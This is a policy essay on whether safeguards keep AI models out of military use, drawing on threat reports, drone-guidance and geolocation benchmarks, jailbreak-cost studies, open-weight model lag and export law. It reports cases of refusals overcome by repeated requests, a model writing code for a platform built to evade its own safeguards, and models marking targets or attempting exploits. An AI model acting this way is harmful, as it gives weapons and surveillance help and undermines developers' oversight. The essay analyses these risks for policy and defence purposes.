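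For propaganda, at least, the companies can gauge results by checking whether anyone outside the operation shared it. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts from the two Chinese campaigns it described in June 2026. In October it banned accounts behind a Russian campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. Counting all of the centre's output as AI uplift would therefore greatly overestimate how much the model helped.

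Companies can use threat reports to advertise their models' capabilities and their own vigilance, and Anthropic uses much of its report to accuse Chinese competitors of copying Claude. But Anthropic gains nothing obvious by admitting that a repeated request overcame a refusal, or that Claude wrote code for a platform designed to get around its own safeguards, so those admissions are probably among the most reliable parts of the report.

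Outsiders have partly confirmed some of the cases. Journalists had already described the products of one surveillance company that Anthropic banned, and Microsoft had reported on a method the Russian spies used against hotel guests. These reports support Anthropic's claims that the operations existed, but not its claims about what Claude did for them. Anthropic cites no outside confirmation for the cases involving the Yemeni rockets, the Russian drones, the Chinese air-defence software and the naval handbooks.

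Basu observes that AI companies are becoming unlikely intelligence agencies. Governments and United Nations panels have usually uncovered secret weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware, but a company like Anthropic may now see the software before there is any hardware to recover. Several governments can examine the same wreckage and compare findings, whereas the public so far has only Anthropic's account of what the Yemeni group asked for and what Claude gave it.

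## How much military help is at stake, and is it available elsewhere?

For some military tasks, the best proprietary models are far ahead of anything a user can download, and for others they are barely ahead at all. In Anthropic's tests, the best Claude model was about twelve times as likely as a leading open-weight model to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, but only slightly better at working out where people lived from their posts. A safeguard can deny a user only the difference between the protected model and the next best thing:

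help denied = help from the protected model − help from the best alternative.

Suppose Claude refuses to label vehicles for an artillery unit, and a downloaded model finds 90 of the 100 vehicles that Claude would have found. Because of the refusal, the unit misses ten vehicles. If Claude couldn't tell a tank from a tractor, the refusal wouldn't have deprived the unit of any useful help.

In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of several Claude models and of open-weight models from Chinese developers, mainly Moonshot's Kimi K3. Some tests involved locating people, and others involved writing software for drones.

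### Finding people

In one test, the researchers took 6,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, hid the location data and asked each model where they were taken. The models couldn't search the web. The median error was 37 km for Claude Mythos Preview and 385 km for Kimi K3. In an earlier study, top players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where street-level images were taken, had a median error of 151 km. The comparison with people is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene.

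The median also exaggerates Kimi K3's weakness. A guess that is 37 km out is of little use to someone hunting a dissident, who needs the occasional guess that is almost exactly right. Mythos Preview, the best model, placed 23.7 percent of the photos within a kilometre. Kimi K3, which is open-weight, placed 16.7 percent, or about 70 percent as many.

The gap was small for text too. The models estimated where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of each user's posts, taken from a 2010 collection. Mythos Preview's median error was 20.1 km and Kimi K3's was 26.4 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. The models could search the web, but only under privacy restrictions, which Anthropic suspects held back the better models. At least one model reliably placed 135 users, or 8 percent, within a kilometre of home. Most of them had revealed their location by mentioning a dormitory,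 a venue or a street.

In a third test, the models had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person, using invented posts from two fictional protest movements. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best Claude models except on the hardest cases, where the people had been more careful to hide their identities. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read the 37,000 words in a typical case, while Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic argues that the time analysts need for this work has protected many people more than secrecy has, and that models are removing the need for that time.

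These tests resemble police surveillance in a city more than war. Anthropic didn't test whether a model can locate someone on a thinly populated battlefield in near real time.

### Steering drones

In the main weapons test, each model wrote software to guide a small simulated drone into a vehicle and could revise the software after each launch. The nine settings ranged from a brightly coloured parked car to vehicles that were camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in every setting, or 540 launches. Claude Opus 5 hit the vehicle in 20 percent of its launches and Kimi K3 in 1.6 percent.

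In another test, the drone had to drop weights near a target, and a flight counted as a success if the median miss was five metres or less. This table compares Kimi K3 with whichever Claude model did best.

| Test | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Photos: median error | 37 km | 385 km |
| Photos: placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 16.7% |
| Posts: median error | 20.1 km | 26.4 km |
| Drone guidance: hits in all settings | 20% | 1.6% |
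| Drone guidance: hits on a parked, bright car | 80% | 15% |
| Dropping weights: still target | almost 100% | 83% |
| Dropping weights: slowly moving target | 77% | 53% |
| Dropping weights: weaving target in gusts | 28% | almost none |

In the dropping test, Kimi K3 was nearly good enough when the target stood still but fell further behind as the task got harder. Similarly, it navigated well with a normal GPS signal but ended more than 100 metres off course when the researchers interfered with the signal, while Opus 5 coped with some of the interference. No model succeeded consistently on the hardest drone settings, so a safeguard would have had little help to withhold there. A safeguard on drone software therefore denies the most help on moderately difficult tasks, which the best models can do and the alternatives can't.

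Opus 5 beat both Mythos models at drone guidance, even though Anthropic reserves Mythos for selected partners. A developer that puts its strictest safeguards on the model with the best overall scores may therefore put weaker safeguards on the model that is most useful for a particular weapon.

### How much the scores show

Anthropic tested its drones only in simulation, with a much simpler camera view than a real drone would have, and the company acknowledges that nothing replaces testing on hardware. It also did not directly measure how much the models add to what people can do without them, and a good drone programmer with ordinary tools might have beaten every model. Someone who gets drone software from a model would still need to obtain the motors and explosive and build the drone.

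Anthropic nevertheless considers the results "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, without the internet, finished software to build on, or help in understanding a failed flight. According to Anthropic, a human partner could help fix most of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. This is convincing for the simulation, where someone working with Kimi K3 would very likely do better than 1.6 percent. It also suggests that the gap between the models would shrink once people were involved.

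The claim is less convincing for real weapons. A human partner could raise the scores, but cheap parts, bad weather and a real camera could just as easily lower them. The group in northern Yemen had people, hardware and Claude, and its rocket test still seems to have failed.

Anthropic also has a stake in the results. It sells the models that did best, and the same publication argues for protecting democracies' lead in computer chips. The published scores don't cover its American competitors, so they can't show how much help an attacker would get from ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok.

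### The price of the cheapest jailbreak

An attacker who doesn't care which model to use can go to the one with the weakest safeguards. If c₁ to cₙ are the costs of jailbreaking each model on the market, the attacker has to pay only

price = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

In FAR.AI's random searches, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the searches found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, so breaking the most expensive model this way must cost over $5,800, if it is possible at all. But an attacker who can use any of these models needs to spend only about $58. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change that price, and making Grok unbreakable would raise it only to $278. Timm and colleagues therefore argue that every frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current ability, needs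 strong safeguards.

Open-weight models would keep the price low even if every proprietary developer managed this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Some models' safeguards hardly need removing. Kimi K3's didn't stop it from trying to write exploits and attack a simulated company network when British and American government testers asked it to, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

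FAR.AI's jailbreak prices apply only to requests about CBRNE weapons and cyberattacks. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading developer's model, usually complied without a jailbreak when Vals AI asked it to mark targets in drone images, so an artillery unit would have had no reason to look for a provider with weaker safeguards.

The weakest-provider argument treats all models as equally useful, which they aren't. An attacker presumably cares about what the help is worth as well as what it costs, and would choose the model with the largest difference between the two:

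gain = max(v₁ − c₁, v₂ − c₂, …, vₙ − cₙ),

where v is the value of each model's help. Suppose a strong model's help is worth $100,000 to a group and costs $50,000 to obtain, while a weak model's help is worth $20,000 and costs $58. The group would pay for the strong model and gain $50,000. If better safeguards raised the cost of the strong model to $90,000, the group would switch to the weak one and gain only $19,942. The safeguards would have cost the group about $30,000, even though the cheapest jailbreak on the market still cost $58.

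In the same example, the group switches to the weak model once the strong model costs more than $80,058. Beyond that point, strengthening the strong model's safeguards has no further effect on this group, and only a better safeguard on the weak model would help.

The government tests of Kimi K3 support this reply. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models, with their outer safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code they like, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. An attacker who can't get past the safeguards on those models and uses Kimi K3 instead therefore gets much less help.

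An attacker can make up for some of that loss by trying repeatedly. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and a real company might notice the first failed attempt.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

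Most estimates put leading open-weight models four to ten months behind the most advanced models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested cyber skills and found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 sets of test questions.

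| Source | What the tests covered | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4's general ability | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public test questions | 4 to 6 months |
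| *How far behind are open models?* | Private test questions | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private questions is probably closer to what an attacker would experience, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on an attacker's particular problem in advance.

The House Homeland Security Committee says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. In September, a US developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, which covers cyber skills overall rather than just building exploits. The committee chairmen, both Republicans, want to restrict Chinese models, so they had reason to choose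 the more striking figure.

The gap also changes whenever somebody releases a model. On October 23, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on a general index of ability, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at the time (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By December 4, the model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The most likely reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November.

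Anthropic's comparison is also one model out of date, because it used Kimi K3 and not Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same model with much more training. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) confirms that Moonshot AI has released the new model's full weights. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on a demanding programming test, against 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Writing guidance software is a kind of programming, so the new model's software would probably hit more simulated vehicles than Kimi K3's did. But Anthropic's models have improved too, and it is unclear whether the gap in Anthropic's comparison has shrunk.

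A six-month lag can be irrelevant if the older model is good enough for the job. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. Kimi K3 dropped its weights close enough to a still target on 83 percent of flights. A group that needed nothing more would gain little from a better model, so a safeguard on Claude would barely affect it.

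For harder tasks, safeguards on the best models delay attackers until they can get similar abilities without safeguards. UK AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest models to find and repair flaws. That works well for software, which a company can often repair in days. It's harder to see what a town near a front line could do with six months' warning of better drones, or how people could take back posts that reveal where they live. Anthropic says researchers still need to learn whether strong models can help defenders with privacy and physical security as they have in cybersecurity.

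### Who can use open-weight models?

Downloading a leading open-weight model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 times what a laptop with 32 gigabytes has. Unlike an army, which can buy its own servers, a militia would probably have to rent them or pay a company that hosts the model, and that company could at least try to watch for misuse.

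Model size is only a temporary obstacle. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If the same lag holds for weapons software, by late 2027 a home computer could do what Opus 5 did in Anthropic's tests.

Running costs are modest for anyone with access to the hardware. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

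China's armed forces have been looking for models they can run themselves. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement notices that the House committees collected. One from July was for DeepSeek at a cyber training facility, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another listed four Chinese model families that had to work on a military network with no internet connection. Others concerned a command system, office work and medical records.

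These notices show what China's military wanted to buy, and the committees didn't identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. But the notices also show that the military would still have access to a language model if it were banned from Claude or ChatGPT. Other armed forces have similar reasons to want open models like DeepSeek's. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* points out that the Pentagon could run open models on its own systems, retrain them for special tasks and avoid depending on one supplier.

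Some evidence also comes from actual attacks. Intruders broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the intruders used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT did not apply to that tool.

### Can developers keep the gap open?

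The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use, but it can try to leave dangerous abilities out. Moonshot says it measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This is more promising than refusal training, which a user with the weights can often reverse, because a model that lacks an ability can't help even if it doesn't refuse. However, someone might restore the ability with further training, and Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write exploits, not its ability to guide drones or locate people.

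Governments have put less pressure on open-weight developers. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Defenders of open release argue that open models also help people protect themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack.

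Proprietary safeguards may also slow open-weight models, because some of their ability comes from copying. The House committees found that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on answers extracted from American models. Military researchers do the same on a smaller scale. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in which researchers used answers from US models to train small, specialised ones that run on local computers.

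If copying matters this much, a safeguard on the strongest model blocks an attacker and also keeps that model's abilities out of the next open-weight release. But a developer that wants training data can, like an attacker, look for the provider with the weakest safeguards. When Claude Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu, the company turned to models it considered less protected.

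## Can safeguards keep military users off civilian models?

Safeguards can deny military users some kinds of help, but they can't keep all of them off a civilian model. An army clerk who asks ChatGPT to translate a delivery note sends the same request as a clerk at a furniture shop, and a filter that checks only the request can't tell them apart. Companies can catch some of the users a filter would miss by checking who holds the account, where the connection comes from and what the user has asked before, but armed groups and state agencies have found ways around these checks too.

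### The argument from hidden purpose

A sceptic about civil-military separation can argue as follows:

1. Much military work consists of ordinary tasks, such as translating documents, fixing software and labelling photographs.
2. Refusal training and classifiers judge the content of a conversation.
3. Whether an ordinary task is military depends on who wants it done and why, and the content needn't reveal either.
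4. So a model that nobody could jailbreak would still serve military users.

How much a request reveals depends on who tends to send it. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the user is military, given the request = odds beforehand × (m / c),

where m is the share of military users who send such a request and c is the share of civilian users who do.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is military. If both groups ask for translations equally often, m / c is 1 and a translation request doesn't help identify military users. If military users are 50 times as likely to ask for labels on the vehicles in an aerial photograph, the chance that the sender of such a request is military rises to about one in 200. Blocking the request would then turn away about 200 civilians for each military user. But if military users are 50,000 times as likely to ask which of those vehicles to shell, the chance rises to about five in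 six, and blocking looks much more reasonable.

The claim that much military work is ordinary is well supported. The Chinese military's procurement notices for language models included office work and medical records, and a Moscow design bureau used Claude to write purchasing enquiries. But ordinary tasks account for only part of a model's military value, and probably not the most dangerous part. Few civilians need guidance software for a ballistic missile. Developers also have little reason to stop an army doctor from translating a patient's notes. The difficult cases are tasks that look ordinary but still help an army fight, such as planning fuel deliveries for an offensive.

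The claim about content is true, but a classifier can read a whole conversation and any uploaded files, not just one request, and users often reveal their purpose in them. The group in northern Yemen asked Claude why its rocket test had gone wrong. The Chinese air-defence researcher set 12 targets in Taiwan as the default scenario. A safeguard that detected such details could act on them without identifying the users. However, these are only the users Anthropic caught. More careful ones may have revealed nothing, and nobody outside their organisations would know.

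The claim that purpose depends on the user is also mostly right, but it is a problem for identity checks as well as filters. Anthropic believes the Russian drone developers were freelancers who took both civilian and military jobs. Even a reviewer who knew exactly who they were couldn't have told which of their programming tasks were for the swarm without knowing about the particular job.

The sceptic is right that making models harder to jailbreak won't keep every military user away, but that doesn't mean safeguards make no difference to military users. Many of the models that Vals AI tested marked targets after a plain request, and developers could withhold that help without knowing anything about the user.

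### Does the problem grow as models become more general?

A 2024 paper by Hickey, who was then at OpenAI, uses the term "distinguishability" for how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. Hickey rates military hardware as highly distinguishable, software as moderately so, and training data and algorithms as hardly distinguishable. A model's abilities become less distinguishable as they broaden. Long-term planning, for example, is useful for running both a company and a military campaign.

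A narrow system can reveal what its owner intends. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly at other jobs. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it wouldn't be very effective against Russian missiles. A general-purpose model doesn't offer this reassurance, because one that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may also be able to predict the path of a long-range one.

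Hickey also proposes a rough measure of how far civilian progress spills over into military ability. If civilian ability rises by x percent and military ability rises by y percent as a result, the conversion rate is

y / x.

A rate near 1 would mean almost every improvement in a civilian product is also a military improvement. Hickey thought the rate was low in 2024, partly because models were too unreliable for many military jobs and armed forces would have had to test them and retrain their staff.

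The rate has probably risen since then, given that small teams have used Claude to write control software for drones. But a single rate can be misleading, because a new model could be a large military advance for one task and almost none for another. Claude's lead over Kimi K3, for example, was large for steering simulated drones and small for working out where people lived.

Hickey nevertheless thinks that safeguards help with "the clear separation of civilian and military applications", because they make harmful answers from civilian models much less likely despite jailbreaks. This is hard to reconcile with Hickey's view that a system is civilian or military depending on who uses it. The two claims are consistent only if they concern different tasks. Safeguards can block help that would be dangerous to give almost anyone, which makes the civilian product less useful to an army. They can't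 block translation or route planning without ruining the product for everyone else.

Hickey was also optimistic partly because there were few developers. Training a leading model was so expensive that few companies could do it, and all of them were American at the time, which made restrictions easier to coordinate. Chinese developers now release open-weight models that are only months behind the leading ones, so military users have more models to choose from.

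Companies, however, can see how their models are used more easily than the governments Hickey mainly writes about. A government can seldom see what a rival asks its own models, whereas Anthropic can usually read what people ask Claude. For governments, Hickey suggests restricting the weapons that models might control, because missiles and aircraft are much easier to inspect than software. The precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors under that treaty could count missiles and check serial numbers, but inspectors would find it hard to confirm which AI model a weapon was running, since its owner could change the software after they left.

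### Personal data in training sets

Khlaaf and colleagues, who are concerned with military intelligence and targeting, argue that part of the problem lies in the model. The data that companies use to train commercial models often includes personal information copied from the internet or bought from data brokers. The details that help an advertiser choose who sees an ad for prams can also help an intelligence service learn who someone is, where they go and whom they know. A model trained on such details may therefore have intelligence value that its developer never intended.

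Developers can't easily remove personal data from a trained model. Researchers have tried "machine unlearning", which adjusts the model to reduce the influence of particular records. Khlaaf and colleagues cite work in which the adjustment itself let an attacker reconstruct the deleted records with high accuracy. Other researchers have recovered training data just by studying a model's answers, so keeping a proprietary model's weights secret doesn't prevent extraction. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that no known method reliably stops personal data in commercial models from contributing to military intelligence and targeting.

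They argue that governments overlooked this because they were preoccupied with CBRN weapons. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold almost no model had reached when the paper appeared. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but not for those trained on personal data. A 2024 order restricted the sale of Americans' sensitive data to countries of concern, but it didn't cover models trained on that data. A broker might therefore be unable to sell a hostile government a list of soldiers' movements, while a company could offer that government a model trained on the list.

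Khlaaf and colleagues cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used in Gaza, as evidence of the danger. They say these systems relied on personal data, made error-prone predictions and contributed to a large civilian death toll. They also acknowledge that none of them is a general-purpose model like Claude. The systems illustrate the danger of choosing targets from personal data, but they don't show how much a commercial chatbot adds to that danger. A closer example is a project that used a face-recognition service to find web pages about a stranger and then had a language model infer the person's name and job.

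The paper's criticism of priorities still held two years later, when Vals AI found no classifier that blocked requests for military targets. Anthropic has since begun to measure how well its models locate people, which suggests that at least one developer now takes the issue more seriously.

The emphasis on training data is less convincing. Anthropic's account-linking test used invented people, who could not have been in any training set, yet the models did well on all but the hardest cases by reasoning about text that the user supplied. The Iran-linked user who compiled handbooks on US naval forces likewise gathered public information and had Claude help organise it.

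Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets and extending restrictions on data to the models trained on it. That would protect someone whose address a model had memorised, but would do much less for someone whose posts an intelligence officer can paste into the conversation. Their worry about targeting seems right, but their remedy would solve less of the problem than they imply.

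### Checking the user instead of the request

If a company can't tell a user's purpose from the request, it can look at who is sending it. This table compares what the main controls can and can't catch.

| Control | Evasion it can catch | Evasion it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | Many disguised requests for forbidden help, whoever sends them | An ordinary request with a hidden purpose |
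| Identity documents | An invented customer | A real person who acts for someone else, or a reseller's hidden customers |
| Region limits | A false address, if the connection reveals the real country | A connection that appears to come from somewhere else |
| Review across sessions | A forbidden task split into pieces on one account or on linked accounts | Pieces sent through unlinked accounts, other companies or a service that keeps no records |

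Identity controls did not stop the platform that resold Claude to life scientists, but the biology classifier still blocked the chikungunya request because it didn't depend on the user's identity. Such a filter would not have stopped the work on the naval handbooks if the user had described it as maritime journalism. A pattern of accounts or connections would have been more useful in that case.

Combining the two kinds of control can reveal more than either does alone. For example, the request to label vehicles left a one in 200 chance that the sender was military. If the account also connects through a relay that is 40 times as common among military users as among civilians, and the two clues are independent, the chance rises to about one in six. That is too low to justify a ban but high enough to justify a closer look.

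Knowing a user's name is of limited use because a passport doesn't show who employs its holder. A militia member in a country where the company operates could pass both the document check and the region check. Through its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic learns more about the purpose of the work by asking organisations who has approved each test. But a company could hardly demand that much from everyone who wants a photograph labelled. Some legitimate users also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist examining pictures of their own country's army.

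Nationality is an even less reliable guide to who is a military user. A rule against foreigners would exclude a French nurse and admit an American who worked for a foreign intelligence service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note on the US export order of June 2026, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time when the order arrived, so it had to cut off Americans as well.

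### What imperfect controls can still achieve

A control that some people evade can still be worth having if it makes military use slower, riskier or less rewarding. Long projects are especially vulnerable to monitoring. If the company has a chance d of detecting the user in each session, the chance of getting through n sessions undetected is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If monitoring detects only 1 percent of sessions, someone who needs five sessions has about a 95 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and someone who needs 200 has about a 13 percent chance. These figures assume that sessions are independent, which real ones aren't, because a user who avoids notice once may know how to do it again. Still, weak monitoring seems much more likely to catch a missile programme than a person who wants one photograph labelled.

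Detection doesn't necessarily end a project. The operator of the reseller platform was back within days of losing its accounts. But a military user who gets caught may also have revealed military information to the company that runs the model. The group in northern Yemen revealed a failed rocket test to an American company, and the Chinese researcher revealed a list of targets and a method for ranking them. A cautious armed force might avoid foreign proprietary models for this reason, even if it could get past every filter. China's search for models that run on networks without an internet connection is consistent with this caution, though an army has other reasons to want them.

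Controls can also push users towards weaker models, as Anthropic's biology classifiers did to the bird-flu researcher. How much this hinders the user depends on the task. A weaker model is a serious handicap for drone guidance but makes very little difference when working out where someone lives.

The added cost of evasion is harder to estimate and may be small. The platform's developer had to build and test software to keep Claude from seeing requests it might reject, but Claude wrote much of the code. Large organisations can also spread such costs over many users. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the company had a second pool ready, which a small militia probably couldn't match.

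These benefits must be large enough to justify the burden on civilians. Anthropic reviewed biology work from adversarial states, and barring every institution in that review would mostly have stopped harmless science. Imperfect controls are easiest to defend when they concentrate on dangerous tasks that civilians rarely do, such as weapons guidance. Controls on ordinary office work would greatly burden civilians while doing little to hinder military users.

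### American law and access to models

Companies choose most of these controls themselves. Sarah Myers West, one of Khlaaf's co-authors, told the news site Defense One that voluntary frameworks are insufficient for uses with life-or-death stakes. Laws could set firmer limits, but those in the United States, China and the European Union distinguish civilian from military use differently, and none deals well with users who hide their purpose.

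Some American export rules depend on who will use a product and for what. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a provision on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The Commerce Department cited this provision in its June 12, 2026 letter restricting access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Reuters obtained the letter and reported that the department feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

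The restriction was far broader, covering foreign nationals everywhere, and the department didn't explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic said the government was worried about a reported jailbreak, which the company considered minor. If that was the reason, the government responded to a weakness in a content safeguard by excluding people by nationality.

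It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has "exported" it to that person's home country. Handing a visiting engineer the secret plans for a jet engine is clearly a release, but someone who asks Claude a question gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department has said potential access to a technology doesn't amount to release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

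The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, as Zhipu tried to do. The essay's counterargument is an analogy to software. Programmers write source code, which computers turn into object code that people can hardly read. A skilled person can recover the source code from the object code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners doesn't cover object code. By the same reasoning, a conversation with a model probably shouldn't count as a release just because someone could use the answers to copy the model's abilities.

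The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for developing controlled items. A rule about answers would suit the misuse cases better, because working guidance code for a missile is dangerous whether it comes from a person or a model, and the rule wouldn't have to exclude the French nurse. But the June letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. A rule about answers also wouldn't solve the hidden-purpose problem, since a translated delivery note isn't controlled technology.

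A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the department's authority. A week later, the department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal removed the immediate reason for a court to decide whether access is an export, so companies still can't be sure whether it is. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance.

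In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau again addressed remote access, this time with an interim rule (BIS, 2026). The rule aims to stop people from getting around chip restrictions by using advanced American chips and servers through data centres in third countries. The announcement concerns computing equipment and doesn't mention access to models. The rule is plainly aimed at users such as a foreign military contractor that rents a server abroad to train its own model. It is less clear that the rule would affect the same contractor if it opened a Claude account.

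### Chinese and European law

China's draft export rules of October 2026 make this distinction more explicit. They would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment of models with restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access. A company could need permission to install a restricted model on a foreign ministry's servers, but answering the ministry's questions from a data centre in China would not count as an export.

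According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology behind AI agents that serve national defence and behind large models trained on key sensitive national data. This would help keep China's military AI from leaving the country, but it wouldn't stop a foreign artillery unit from using a Chinese civilian chatbot, because the unit would be using a service without receiving the underlying technology.

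The European Union's AI Act separates uses by purpose. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that people put on the market, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A private contractor's system can qualify as well as an army's, because the type of organisation doesn't matter. The word "exclusively" matters for commercial models because Recital 24, which explains the exclusion, says that a system with both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act and that its provider has to comply. A military system also comes under the Act if someone starts using it for civilian work.

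The same recital leaves armed forces free to use such a system for defence. If an army in the EU had a civilian chatbot label vehicles for its artillery, the company would still have to meet the Act's requirements for the chatbot, but the Act wouldn't regulate how the artillery used the labels. The exclusion of military uses reflects member states' responsibility for their own security and the view that international law is better suited to regulating military AI. Any limit on the army's use of the chatbot would have to come from other law or from its agreement with the company.

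## What becomes of the safeguards when an armed force is the customer?

An armed force that buys a model may never need a jailbreak, because the developer can agree to remove or loosen most of the safeguards. Anthropic supplied the US military with a separate version of Claude, under looser terms, on systems the company couldn't see into. Its remaining limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons were promises in a contract. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those limits too.

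### How the military's Claude differed from the public one

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic later sued the Pentagon, and Judge Rita Lin described Claude Gov's safeguards in her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

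| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Gives prompts a risk score but can't intervene |
| What Anthropic can see | Most conversations, and the results of monitoring | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Usage policy | Broad bans, including on targeting | Allows foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

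Suppose an analyst asked Claude Gov for help with a forbidden surveillance project. The request might get a high risk score, but the score couldn't block the answer, and nobody at Anthropic would see it. The model might still refuse because of its training. If it complied, Anthropic would have to learn of the breach some other way, such as from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

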